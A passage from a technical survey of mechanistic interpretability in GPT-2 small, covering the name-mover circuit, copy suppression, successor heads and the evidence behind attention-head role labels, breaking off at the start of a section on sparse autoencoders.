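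The induction heads are a plausible source of this dependence. They attend to the word after the first "John", which is "and" in "John and Mary" and "went" in "Mary and John went". The experiments patched whole layers rather than single heads, so they do not show which head supplies which part.

Two other studies support the general picture. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which also used sparse autoencoders, found that the two name orders use subtly different circuits, which earlier work had not distinguished. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) approximated the activations at each stage of the circuit as an average plus three vectors, which represent the correct name, the repeated name and their order. They found these approximations both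 sufficient and necessary for the task, and no other set of attributes that they tried worked better. In these templates, the order of the names determines which side of "and" each one is on, so the result fits either description.

### S-inhibition heads can also pull attention towards "Mary"

The "and" signal changes what the S-inhibition heads seem to do. Kissane and colleagues followed one route, from layer 5 through L8H6 to the query of L9H9. Let $a$ be the output of layer 5 at the second "John", and $r$ the residual stream at whichever name comes after "and". If L8H6 attends fully to the second "John", and setting layer normalisation aside, the route adds this term to the score with which L9H9 reads that name from "to":

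$$\frac{1}{8}\,\bigl(W_{OV}^{\text{L8H6}}\, a\bigr)^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{L9H9}}\, r$$

Sparse autoencoders split $a$ and $r$ into features, so the term becomes a sum over pairs of features. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variation in the score over 100 prompts. The parts the autoencoders did not capture explained only about 15%.

In "Mary and John … John", the term lowers attention to the name after "and", which is the wrong answer. This is inhibition as Wang and colleagues described it. But the term raises attention to the name after "and" when it is the right answer, as in "John and Mary … John", so there the S-inhibition heads are partly boosting "Mary".

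The attention patterns could not have revealed this, because a head's attention weights sum to one, so pulling attention towards "Mary" and pushing it away from "John" look alike. The result covers one route through one S-inhibition head and comes from decomposing a score, not from intervening on the route. The other three S-inhibition heads may divide the work differently.

### How much of the task the 26 heads explain

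To test the whole account, Wang and colleagues kept the output of each of the 26 heads only at the positions where that head has a role. They mean-ablated all other head outputs, left the MLPs in place, and then applied three criteria.

**Faithfulness** measures whether the isolated circuit does the task as well as the full model. The circuit's gap was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87%. This test is weak on its own, because a circuit with half as many heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads or the three late additions, was about as faithful.

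A circuit is **complete** if it and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The difference between them was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. When they used an algorithm to search for damaging sets, the difference reached 3.09, almost the entire original gap. One such set was L9H9, L9H6, L5H8, L5H5 and L2H2, which mixes three classes and has no obvious interpretation. The model must therefore have other ways of doing the task, which Wang and colleagues did not identify.

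**Minimality** is the criterion that each head is needed. A head met it if, with some set of the other heads already removed, removing that head too changed the gap. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the original gap, but the size of the change varied widely. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the gap was 0.24. Restoring only L8H10 raised it to 1.01, and restoring only L7H3 raised it to 0.43. Removing L9H0 or L11H9 changed the gap by just 0.04.

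The test also counts changes in either direction. With L9H9 and L10H0 already removed, removing L9H6 raised the gap from 1.91 to 2.11, so L9H6 passed even though the circuit did better without it. This is little evidence against L9H6, which has a large direct effect on the logits in the intact model, but it shows that the minimality criterion is easy to meet.

L0H10 also clearly contributes on these sentences, although the tests on random tokens excluded it from the duplicate-token heads. With L0H10 and the other two heads of that class removed, the gap was 0.60, and putting back L0H10 alone brought it to 1.66. It is less certain that L0H10 contributes by detecting the repeat, because on web text it attends strongly to the current token.

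The MLPs also matter. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP except the first, the gap fell to −1.1. The 26 heads account for how information moves between positions, but how the MLPs transform it along the way is still undescribed.

### When both names repeat

Under the three-step procedure, the model should fail if "Mary" is also repeated, because striking out repeated names leaves none. When Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about "Mary" between the two clauses, the gap fell to 1.23 and the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about "John". The model does worse when both names repeat, as the procedure implies, but the procedure does not explain why it still gets most cases right.

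In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on such sentences, with 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Gap, full model | Gap, isolated circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" occurs once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

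The first row closely reproduces the original faithfulness figure. In the other two, the circuit does better than the full model, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", and the ablation replaces their activity at every other position with an average. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal about the repeated "John" but not the repeated "Mary", which steers the circuit to the right answer every time. In the full model, the S-inhibition head L8H6 splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

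Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking and stress that it is a by-product of the test, not something the model does. It also helps explain the original 87% score. The standard templates repeat only the name "John" and never require the missing paths, so averaging out those heads at all other positions removes little that matters.

The heads' roles held up better than the isolated circuit. Attention to the expected tokens changed by 0.05 or less for most heads in the circuit, with L8H6 the main exception. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they recovered all the original heads and only had to add connections from the extra tokens. The overlap in connections was 92% when "Mary" appeared twice and 85% when it appeared three times. The heads seem to do similar jobs on these close variants of the templates, although nobody has explained how the full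 model chooses "Mary" when both names repeat.

### Beyond the templates

Even the success rate depends on the test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% right on the paper's own prompts for the task, far below 99.3%. The figures may count different things, since 99.3% requires only that "Mary" outscore "John", and some other word can still outscore both. The rate at which "Mary" outscores "John" is stable across prompts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small and five similar models on 12 templates and 149 names and found rates between 98.9% and 99.8%.

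He and colleagues then asked how few heads are enough to change the model's answer. They paired sentences that differ only in which name repeats, and so have different answers. At the final "to", they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with their outputs on the partner sentence, and counted a success if the model switched to the partner's answer. Over 2,048 sentence pairs, none of the 144 heads and none of the 10,296 pairs of heads succeeded more than 90% of the time, but a set of three did.

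This is compatible with a circuit of 26 heads. The other heads still run during the swap, and those in later layers respond to the three heads' new outputs, so the three can redirect the answer without doing the whole task.

The five similar models share GPT-2 small's architecture and differ from one another only in the random seed used in training. In each of them, exactly one pair of heads was enough. Retraining the same architecture can therefore produce a model that does the task equally well with a different number of key heads. A role found for L9H9 in the published weights is not evidence about head 9 of layer 9 in a retrained copy.

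For those weights, the evidence is strong for the name movers, the negative name movers and the S-inhibition heads, with the amendment from Kissane and colleagues. Experiments tested the effects of all three classes on these templates, and also what the first two write. The evidence is weaker for the backup heads, which Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate thoroughly. All the evidence comes from sentences in which one person gives or says something to another, and from ablations that replace a head's output with an average over similar sentences. These experiments cannot show what a head contributes when no name repeats.

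Wang and colleagues also tested these heads outside the templates, on doubled sequences of random tokens. Most of the name movers and backup name movers contributed positively to the logit of the token that induction predicts, and the negative name movers contributed negatively. Because these tokens are rarely names, the label "name mover" is probably too narrow for what L9H9 does on ordinary text, though it describes well what the head does with John and Mary.

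## Labels from other single tasks: comparison, acronyms, agreement and brackets

Researchers have also looked for the heads behind four other behaviours in GPT-2 small: predicting a year later than a given one, spelling out an acronym, making a verb agree with its subject, and closing brackets in code. (The next section covers tasks in which the model continues a sequence.) The resulting labels vary a lot in quality. Some come from interventions that also show what information the head carries, while others describe a pattern that someone saw in a few attention maps.

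### Years later than the start year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They used 120 nouns that can have a duration, and start years that the model splits into two tokens, such as "17" and "32". If $Y$ is the second of these tokens and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit continuation $y$, their measure is

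$$\sum_{y > Y} p_y \; - \sum_{y \le Y} p_y$$

It can range from −1 to 1 and averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences.

Hanna and colleagues then used path patching with altered sentences in which the start year ends in "01". With this change, a component that carries the start year pushes the model towards years that are too early. The two sentences differ only in those two digits, so any effect must come from information about them. The MLPs of layers 8 to 11 and one head, L9H1, had the largest direct effects on the prediction. An MLP cannot read other positions, so they searched for the heads that supply these four MLPs. MLP 9 relies on L9H1, and MLP 8 relies on L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8 and L8H11.

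To check the result, they ran nearly the whole model on the altered sentences and kept the original input only along the paths through these seven heads and four MLPs. The measure was 0.727, about nine tenths of the full model's. When they swapped the inputs, it fell to −0.366. Both figures are for the heads and MLPs together, so they don't measure any one head's contribution.

At the last position, these heads attend to the start year's final two digits, and their output raises the score of those same digits more than that of any other token. The MLPs of layers 9 to 11 then raise the later years. So the heads fetch the number and the MLPs do the comparing. (The captions of two figures in the paper name L7H11 and L8H10 where the circuit has L7H10 and L8H11, which looks like a slip.)

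An ordinary induction head would do the same, because the final "17" has occurred before and "32" followed it. L5H1, L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 have the four highest induction scores in the model, and the repeated stretch, "the year 17", is long enough even for L5H1. These four heads are probably just doing induction when they fetch the start year on this template. However, this explanation fits badly with a result from Hanna and colleagues. After "17YY is smaller than 17", which also repeats "17", the model always predicted YY, as induction alone would, but it relied on other heads and MLPs.

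It is also unclear what form the year takes in the heads' output. When Hanna and colleagues erased all the information about the year that a linear method could read from that output, the measure fell only to 0.647.

Three earlier heads, L0H1, L0H3 and L0H5, work with the first four MLPs to shape the values that the seven heads read at the start year. L0H1 and L0H5 attend to tokens identical to the current one, so at a number that has not occurred before, they probably read mostly that number itself. They would then help encode the year, but there is no similar explanation for L0H3.

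### Three-letter acronyms

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied prompts like "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should continue with "W", "V" and "Z". They built 800 such names from common nouns, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. Each noun splits into two tokens, its capital letter and the rest. On average, the right letter's logit was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong capital.

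The acronym study used activation patching, which, unlike path patching, lets a head's output from an altered prompt affect everything after it. The altered prompts changed the word whose letter comes next, the words before it, or the letters already written, which showed which heads carry each kind of information.

García-Carrasco and colleagues identified L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4 by altering the word whose letter comes next, and call them letter movers. From the last token written, these heads attend mostly to that word's capital letter. The capital has a space before it in the noun but not in the acronym, so the two are different tokens, and the sum of the four heads' OV matrices maps the first to the second. This pattern is faint for L8H11 alone, so the evidence from the weights is weaker for this head than for the group.

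For L10H10, the patching turns Vig and Belinkov's hypothesis about acronyms into a tested role, at least on made-up three-letter names.

Altering the earlier words had smaller effects, spread over many heads. L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11 bring information about the previous word to the next word's capital letter. L5H8 and two of the letter movers, L8H11 and L10H10, then carry it to the position where the model makes its prediction. García-Carrasco and colleagues call L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11 previous-token heads, "or fuzzy versions of it", because of their average attention patterns. The evidence for this label is weakest for L1H0, which is not among the ten heads with the highest previous-token scores on random tokens.

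In the acronym task, L5H8, whose label as an induction head was already in doubt, attends mostly to the end of the previous word and to the next capital. The end of the previous word is the token that followed the capital matching the last letter written, so L5H8 may be doing a loose kind of induction that ignores whether a space comes before the letter. This is a guess based only on the positions the head attends to.

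To test the eight heads together, García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads with averages over the prompts, then restored the eight one at a time. With every head averaged, the right letter scored lower than the best wrong one. Restoring L8H11 alone raised the third letter's lead over the best wrong letter from about −1 to about 2, and restoring all eight returned the lead to the full model's level. The averages preserve what the prompts share, including their layout, so this test cannot find heads that detect that an acronym is due.

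They also tested how the letter movers find the first word when no letter has been written yet. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third capitals hardly changed L8H11's attention. Swapping how strongly earlier heads attend from those two capitals to the first token of the text changed it much more. With both swaps, the model's average first prediction became the third word's letter. Attention to the first token generally falls as the text goes on, so later heads can use its strength as a rough measure of a token's position.

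Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether heads with the same label are interchangeable. They swapped the QK matrices of two heads, then the OV matrices, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They used these changes to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published acronym groups scored 0.16 and random groups averaged −0.18, so the labels capture a real but loose similarity. The best grouping their AI system proposed scored 0.30.

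### Verb agreement

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, tested whether the model prefers "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". He replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt in which some condition, such as the number of subjects, was reversed. Replacing L11H7's output had the largest effect. He then built a set of heads one at a time, keeping each head that improved accuracy while the outputs of heads outside the set were replaced with outputs from other prompts.

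On the simplest prompts, which consist of a name alone, the method found 12 heads that reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. Guessing would score 0.50, so there was little behaviour to explain. The method did worse on plural subjects, where 23 heads reached 0.53 and the full model 0.88. With all the variations combined, it selected 125 of the 144 heads, which reached only 0.80, while the full model was always right.

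Africa named the heads' roles by looking at attention maps for four short sentences. L0H8 and L1H0 spread their attention over the earlier words ("diffuse subject-scanner"), L1H1 attends to "and" ("conjunction-tracking"), and L0H4 and L6H0 attend either mostly to the current token or evenly ("invariant"). The maps show attention from the verb, but in the task the model predicts the verb, so it cannot attend from it. Africa calls the analysis inconclusive and says the heads may just be attending to the first token or to a name. The interventions support only the claim that these heads affect the choice of verb form.

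*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tests this kind of label more directly, on four GPT-2 heads that earlier work had singled out because their attention links verbs with their subjects. Redirecting the attention of all four to a distractor weakened but did not eliminate the model's preference for continuations that fit the true subject. Evidence that the four heads matter more than a random baseline was limited and conflicting.

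### Closing brackets

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models unfinished lines of code such as "print(str(691", which needs two closing brackets. The tokenizer has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model must choose among them. GPT-2 small is always right for one and two brackets, right 49% of the time for three, and never right for four.

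Rai and colleagues compiled their list of GPT-2 small heads by projecting each head's output at the last position onto the vocabulary, as in direct logit attribution, and counting how often the correct bracket token scored highest of the four. They did not patch or ablate individual heads to get the list. Twelve heads reached 70% for at least one depth, and only L9H10 did so for two depths (one bracket and two).

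A head can pass the test at a single depth by always favouring the same bracket token, whatever the code. It then scores 100% at that depth and 0% at the others. The 11 heads that passed at one depth may be doing just this. L7H6, for example, passed at four brackets, where the model itself always fails. L9H10 passed at two depths, which a fixed preference cannot do, so its output must depend on the code. Even so, the count does not measure the size of a head's contribution or show that the model uses it.

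Rai and colleagues intervened on groups of heads by multiplying their outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting the 60 top-ranked heads brought GPT-2 small close to 100% for three brackets but did not solve the four-bracket case. Sixty heads are more than 40% of the model's heads, so this is weak evidence about any one of them.

### The labels and their evidence

| Heads | Task | Role claimed | Kind of test |
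|---|---|---|---|
| L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11, L9H1 | Years | pass the start year to the MLPs | Intervention |
| L0H1, L0H3, L0H5 | Years | help encode the start year | Intervention |
| L8H11, L9H9, L10H10, L11H4 | Acronyms | letter mover | Intervention, plus weights |
| L1H0, L2H2, L4H11 | Acronyms | fuzzy previous-token head | Intervention for the effect, attention patterns for the name |
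| L5H8 | Acronyms | carries the previous word's letter forward | Intervention for the effect, attention patterns for the source |
| L0H8, L1H0 | Verb agreement | diffuse subject-scanner | Intervention for the effect, **attention patterns only** for the role |
| L1H1 | Verb agreement | conjunction-tracking | Intervention for the effect, **attention patterns only** for the role |
| L0H4, L6H0 | Verb agreement | invariant | Intervention for the effect, **attention patterns only** for the role |
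| L11H4, L11H6, L11H7 | Verb agreement | affect the verb form, no specific role | Intervention |
| L9H10 | Brackets | favours the right token for one and two brackets | Output scores, no intervention on the head alone |
| L1H1, L2H6, L8H5, L11H8 | Brackets | favour the right token for one bracket | Same |
| L1H4, L4H5, L5H3, L10H3 | Brackets | favour the right token for two brackets | Same |
| L6H3, L10H5 | Brackets | favour the right token for three brackets | Same |
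| L7H6 | Brackets | favours the right token for four brackets | Same |

### What a task label leaves open

Even for the best of these labels, the evidence shows only that a head takes part in one behaviour on one kind of prompt. As with the sentences about Mary and John, the tests miss anything a head does identically on both of the prompts being compared, such as anything it does with the word "war" in the year sentences. They also miss any work that isn't needed for these prompts. So the table is not evidence that the heads it omits have no role, or that the heads it lists have only one.

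A label can also describe the behavior a test found too narrowly. The label "name mover" already looked too narrow for L9H9, and in the acronym task the head moves letters. This fits the broader description of a head that copies a token it attends to.

Hanna and colleagues reversed the sentence to "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". The answer should now be below 32, but the model still predicted later years, using the same heads and MLPs. A name like "greater-than head" would wrongly imply that these heads act only when a later year is right, since they evidently fetch the number either way.

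Labels can fail on ordinary text too. Earlier work on the Mary and John task had labelled a head in Pythia-160M, another small model, as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

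## Close studies of single heads: copy suppression and succession

Two papers from 2023 each studied a kind of head, whereas most earlier work had started from a task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues) tried to account for everything L10H7 does on ordinary text. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues) described heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". In GPT-2 small, L9H1 does this. The evidence about L10H7 is much broader than the evidence about L9H1, because the most detailed work on succession used a larger model.

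### How L10H7 suppresses copies

On the sentences about Mary and John, L10H7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the right name. McDougall and colleagues explain this as one case of a general behaviour that they call copy suppression. It has three steps, shown here for "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text. At "and", they favour "love".
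2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. Its output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" ahead.

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanies the paper, that without L10H7 the model ends the proverb with a second "love".

Their first test used OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training text. They mean-ablated L10H7's effect on the output and ranked token positions by how much the loss rose. The top 5% of positions made up half of the head's benefit. In a sample of these, 80% met three conditions:

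- One of the ten tokens that the model favoured on entry to L10H7 had already occurred in the text.
- That token was among the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was also among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

The study used the logit lens, which computes logits from the residual stream as if it were the final one, to see what the model favoured at that stage. The sample contains only positions where the head helps a lot, so it can't show what the head does elsewhere.

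### The evidence in the weights

The weights allow a test of steps 2 and 3 on the whole vocabulary. For step 3, suppose that L10H7 gives all its attention to one position, which holds information about one token only. Ignoring layer normalisation, its effect on all the logits is then one column of the matrix

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_E$ holds the token embeddings, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP, and $W_U$ holds the vectors with which the model computes each token's logit. (McDougall and colleagues call these the unembedding vectors.) The first MLP belongs in the formula because later layers seem to recognise a token mainly by that MLP's output. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP even lowered the average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

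For 84.7% of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token's own logit is among the ten it lowers most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of", "the" and "their". In real text, when L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token's logit was among the ten it lowered most in 78.2% of cases.

For step 2, the matching matrix is

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

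Each row stands for a token the model is about to predict, and each column for a token the head could attend to. In 95.7% of rows, the largest entry is in the column for the same token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so L10H7 might just match any two similar vectors. To check, McDougall and colleagues added the first MLP's output to the query side too, which makes the query represent the current token instead of the predicted one. The match became much weaker. L3H0, the duplicate-token head, showed the opposite pattern, as expected if it matches the current token and L10H7 matches the predicted one.

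### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of L10H7's effect the three steps explain by removing everything else the head does and measuring how much of the effect remained. They made two cuts to the head's output at each position.

- **Where it reads from:** of all the earlier tokens, they kept the contributions of only the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that position. They replaced the rest with averages.
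- **What it writes:** of each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the very token it came from.

They compared the model's predictions before and after with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi(t)$ is the normal probability of token $t$ and $\pi'(t)$ its probability after the intervention, then

$$D = \sum_t \pi(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)}$$

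Let $\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}$ be the average of this over OpenWebText when only copy suppression remains, and $\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$ the average when the head's whole direct effect on the logits gives way to its mean. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}} = 76.9\%$$

For example, if mean ablation shifted the predictions by 0.100, the reduced head would shift them by about 0.023. So the figure is not the share of positions at which L10H7 suppresses copies. It also leaves out the head's effects through later layers, though most of the head's effect on loss is direct. Among the 1% of positions where ablating the head changes the predictions most, the figure rises to 88.1%.

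The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains depends on the measure. It was 82% when McDougall and colleagues used the average change in loss, but only 45% when they used the size of the change at each position, whether up or down. KL divergence barely changes when the probability of an already improbable token changes, even if that token turns out to be the right one. They also applied the same cuts to the other heads in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 had the highest share, but many other heads exceeded 50%. A head with a quite different role can therefore score well above zero, so 76.9% is weaker evidence than it would be if other heads scored near zero.

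### What the remainder may be

Most of the shortfall comes from restricting what the head writes. The share was 81.1% with only that restriction and 95.2% with only the restriction on where the head reads.

One likely reason is that L10H7 also suppresses close relatives of the token it attends to. In 42% of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most, but another token was lowered more. In 90% of those cases, the most lowered token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or "wrapping" for "Wrap". The cut keeps only the direction of the exact token, so it discards part of this suppression. I would count such cases as copy suppression, as do McDougall and colleagues, who suggest "semantic copy suppression" as the better description.

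A larger gap concerns how L10H7 detects that the model is predicting a token. The 76.9% test kept the head's actual attention weights for the tokens it retained, which left those weights unexplained. A stricter test recomputed the attention using only the unembedding vectors of the tokens in the text, and it recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related forms and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary raised that to 61%. The queries must therefore depend on something besides the predicted token's own direction, which the study could not identify. According to the accompanying post, the group had long believed that this direction was the main input, until this experiment showed otherwise.

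L10H7 could also have a second, unrelated role. McDougall and colleagues examined the 57 worst failures of the stricter test, out of 6,000 cases. In 39 of them the head attended most to a capitalised word, a far higher share than such words make up in text. They take this as a sign that the test missed copy suppression of names, not that the head was doing something else. This seems plausible, but it rests on few failures.

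The study does not establish why training produced such a head. L10H7's direct effect spreads the predicted probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the reverse. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that negative heads hedge the model's predictions, though McDougall and colleagues warn that the reduced confidence could be a side effect. L10H7 also hurts predictions at almost as many positions as it helps them. This isn't unique to negative heads, since the direct effects of L8H10 and L9H5 are harmful at more than half of positions but still beneficial on average.

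### L11H10 and copy suppression elsewhere

L11H10, the other negative name mover, also does copy suppression, but the evidence is thinner. On the Mary and John sentences, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the name movers pass to each negative head with its value on sentences about unrelated names. The extra attention to "Mary" over "John" nearly vanished in both L10H7 (0.08) and L11H10 (0.0006). Both heads therefore depend on an earlier prediction of "Mary", as the first step requires. L11H10 also responds to L10H7. Once L10H7 has lowered a token, L11H10 has less to suppress, and if L10H7 is missing, L11H10 suppresses more, which is a form of the self-repair covered in a later section.

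The 76.9% figure is for L10H7 only. The accompanying post applies it loosely to both heads, though it also describes L11H10 as a copy suppressor "to a lesser extent".

On repeated sequences of random tokens, L10H7 attends somewhat like an induction head, but it lowers the logit of the token that induction predicts, and does so more than any other head. Copy suppression also explains this behavior, without a separate "anti-induction" role. The induction heads in layers 5 to 7 have already predicted that token by layer 10, so a copy suppressor should attend to it and lower its logit.

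Similar heads exist in GPT-2 medium and, in weaker form, in the Pythia models. Copy suppression may also matter when a prompt contradicts a fact that a model has learned. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) found that heads which favour the learned fact seem to do so by general copy suppression rather than by picking out the false statement, since strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

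### L9H1 and the next day of the week

The work on succession began in GPT-2 small. Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, gave the model seven prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", one for each day, and the model completed all of them correctly. They then replaced each head's output with its average over prompts that had a random word in place of the day. Ablating L10H3 hurt the model's performance the most.

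When the logit lens was applied to one head at a time, L9H1 was the only head whose output ranked the right day above the other six on every prompt, although it also favoured some irrelevant tokens. L10H3 instead mostly favoured the day already in the prompt, with an average probability of 0.59. L6H9 (0.81), L8H1 (0.55) and L7H10 (0.41) also copied that day. L6H9 and L7H10 probably did so by ordinary induction, since "is" occurs twice in the prompt and the day follows the first one.

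Gould and colleagues concluded that L9H1 and L10H3 can do most of the task between them. When they mean-ablated every other head, the two heads' outputs hardly changed, but the model's predictions were poor. To get good predictions, they also had to restore L8H1, L8H6 and L8H8, which seem to prepare the last position by bringing in the general subject of days and time.

They had more success when they took the two heads out of the model. They computed the first MLP's output from the token embeddings alone, fed it to L9H1 and L10H3, and forced both heads to attend only to the day. They then passed the sum of the heads' outputs through the MLP of layer 9, which lowers the logit of the day already in the prompt. This combination gave the right answer on all seven prompts. For months it was right on 11 of 12, and its one error was "Aug" instead of "August". For the numbers 1 to 100, an even simpler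 version was right on 83, although the full model did badly on the same prompts.

Forcing the attention made the heads look better than they are in the running model. On the original prompts, L9H1 gives the day only 0.21 of its attention on average, with most of the rest going to the start of the text. That share depends on what the model is predicting. By the end of layer 8, the leading prediction is usually "tomorrow". Adding five times the vector for "tomorrow" to the stream there raised L9H1's attention to the day to 0.59, and subtracting the same amount cut it to 0.03. So L9H1 can increment, but how much the model uses that ability depends on the context.

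L10H7 was among the heads whose removal improved the answer on the day prompts. Copy suppression as defined doesn't predict this, because the right day never occurs in the prompt. Perhaps lowering the score for "Monday" also lowers the scores for the other days, whose vectors are similar, but the study did not test that.

### The successor score and the first MLP

In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues test a head's weights for succession, using the same matrix as the test of what L10H7 writes. The test uses tokens from eight kinds of sequence: the numbers 1 to 200, number words, ordinals like "first", days, months, the short forms of days and months, and the letters of the alphabet. A head passes the test for "Monday" if the value for "Tuesday" in that token's column is larger than the value for any other day. The successor score is the share of tokens for which the head passes, and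 a head that scores above half is a successor head.

This standard is less demanding than the one L10H7 met, because "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the six other days, while the token that L10H7 suppresses has to be among the ten lowest-scoring in the entire vocabulary. The successor score also doesn't measure whether the head ever attends to a day.

The first MLP converts each token into a form that the head can use, but it does not do the incrementing. Gould and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B by training a small decoder to predict the next token from the residual stream just after the first MLP. The decoder produced the successor less than 1% of the time and mostly gave common continuations, such as "morning" after "Sunday". The step from "Sunday" to "Monday" must therefore happen later, and the isolated assembly from the study of days shows that L9H1 can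 perform it.

### What comes only from larger models

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, but GPT-2 large has none by their definition. They describe one head in detail, L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B.

In that model, a sparse autoencoder trained on the first MLP's output produced ten features, one for each final digit. The feature for 2, for example, is active on "2", "32" and "172", and is also the feature for "February" and "twelve". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made L12H0 favour "eighth". Such edits towards a larger digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

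They did not work for days or letters, so this account does not explain the standard example, "Monday" to "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues found the same digit features in Pythia-2.8B and in a version of GPT-2 medium, which makes it likely, though only by inference, that L9H1 uses something similar for numbers.

The study of ordinary text also used Pythia-1.4B. Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages of 512 tokens and looked for positions where ablating the direct effect of L12H0 raised the loss. Succession accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in loss. Predicting acronyms, predicting some later item in a sequence, and copying an earlier token accounted for smaller shares, and 29% fit none of these four categories. They also collected 64 prompts that needed the next number or letter in a list, and L12H0 raised the right answer more than any other head did on all 64.

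Assigning each of these roles to L9H1 would be a mistake. L9H1 is not among the four letter movers that García-Carrasco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, so the acronym role may belong to other heads. Predicting a later item looks like a better match, because L9H1 had the largest direct effect of any head on the sentences about years. But Hanna and colleagues found that the heads in their circuit mainly raise the start year's own digits, while the MLPs raise the later years. A head that increments should favour 33 after 32, so the two accounts of L9H1 don't yet agree.

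### What ordinary text adds, and what it costs

Testing a head on only one kind of input can give the wrong idea of how many roles it has. L10H7 got the name "negative name mover" from sentences with two names, and on random tokens it would be called an "anti-induction head". Only a test across ordinary text could show that a single description covers most of what it does. L12H0 looks like a head with one role on sequences of days and numbers, but tests on ordinary text showed that it also completes acronyms.

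McDougall and colleagues measured L10H7's whole direct effect on ordinary text, the kind the model was trained on, so we can ask what fraction of that effect copy suppression explains. Neither study of succession gives the corresponding fraction for L9H1. Kissane and colleagues used natural passages to test L5H1, which does induction on long matches. But they chose passages that contain repeats, so the tests don't show how much of L5H1's work is induction. The features that sparse autoencoders attribute to L9H1 and L10H7, covered later, give more evidence about what else the two heads do.

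Neither group reports its hours, but the account of the L10H7 project gives some idea of the effort involved. Three researchers did the main work during a mentoring programme in 2023, with two more advising. Their most productive method was to write a version of the ablation, search OpenWebText for places where it failed although the head was clearly suppressing a copy, find out why, change the ablation, and repeat. This is how they noticed that the head suppresses related forms. One of them also spent almost two weeks on an idea about self-repair that the results never supported.

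Some of these methods are easy to apply to other heads. Anyone can compute the matrix of what a head writes for all 144 heads and search it for a pattern, as the successor score does. The final test takes more work, because an ablation that preserves only copy suppression is useless for a head that does something else. Each new head needs its own hypothesis and ablation, and a head like L12H0 needs a separate rule for every role. L10H7 may have been a favourable case, since McDougall and colleagues found no head as clean when they looked for copy suppressors in larger models.

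## Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs: how a feature is traced to a head

The study of L10H7 started from a hypothesis about the head, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers look for patterns first. An SAE learns, without labels, to break a model's activations into many simpler parts called features. A researcher then looks for a pattern in the texts that activate each feature. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on the attention output of each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, which led them to the difference between L5H1 and L5H5 and to the "and" signal in the sentences about Mary and John. They also devised a way to divide each feature among the heads of its layer.

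### What goes into each SAE

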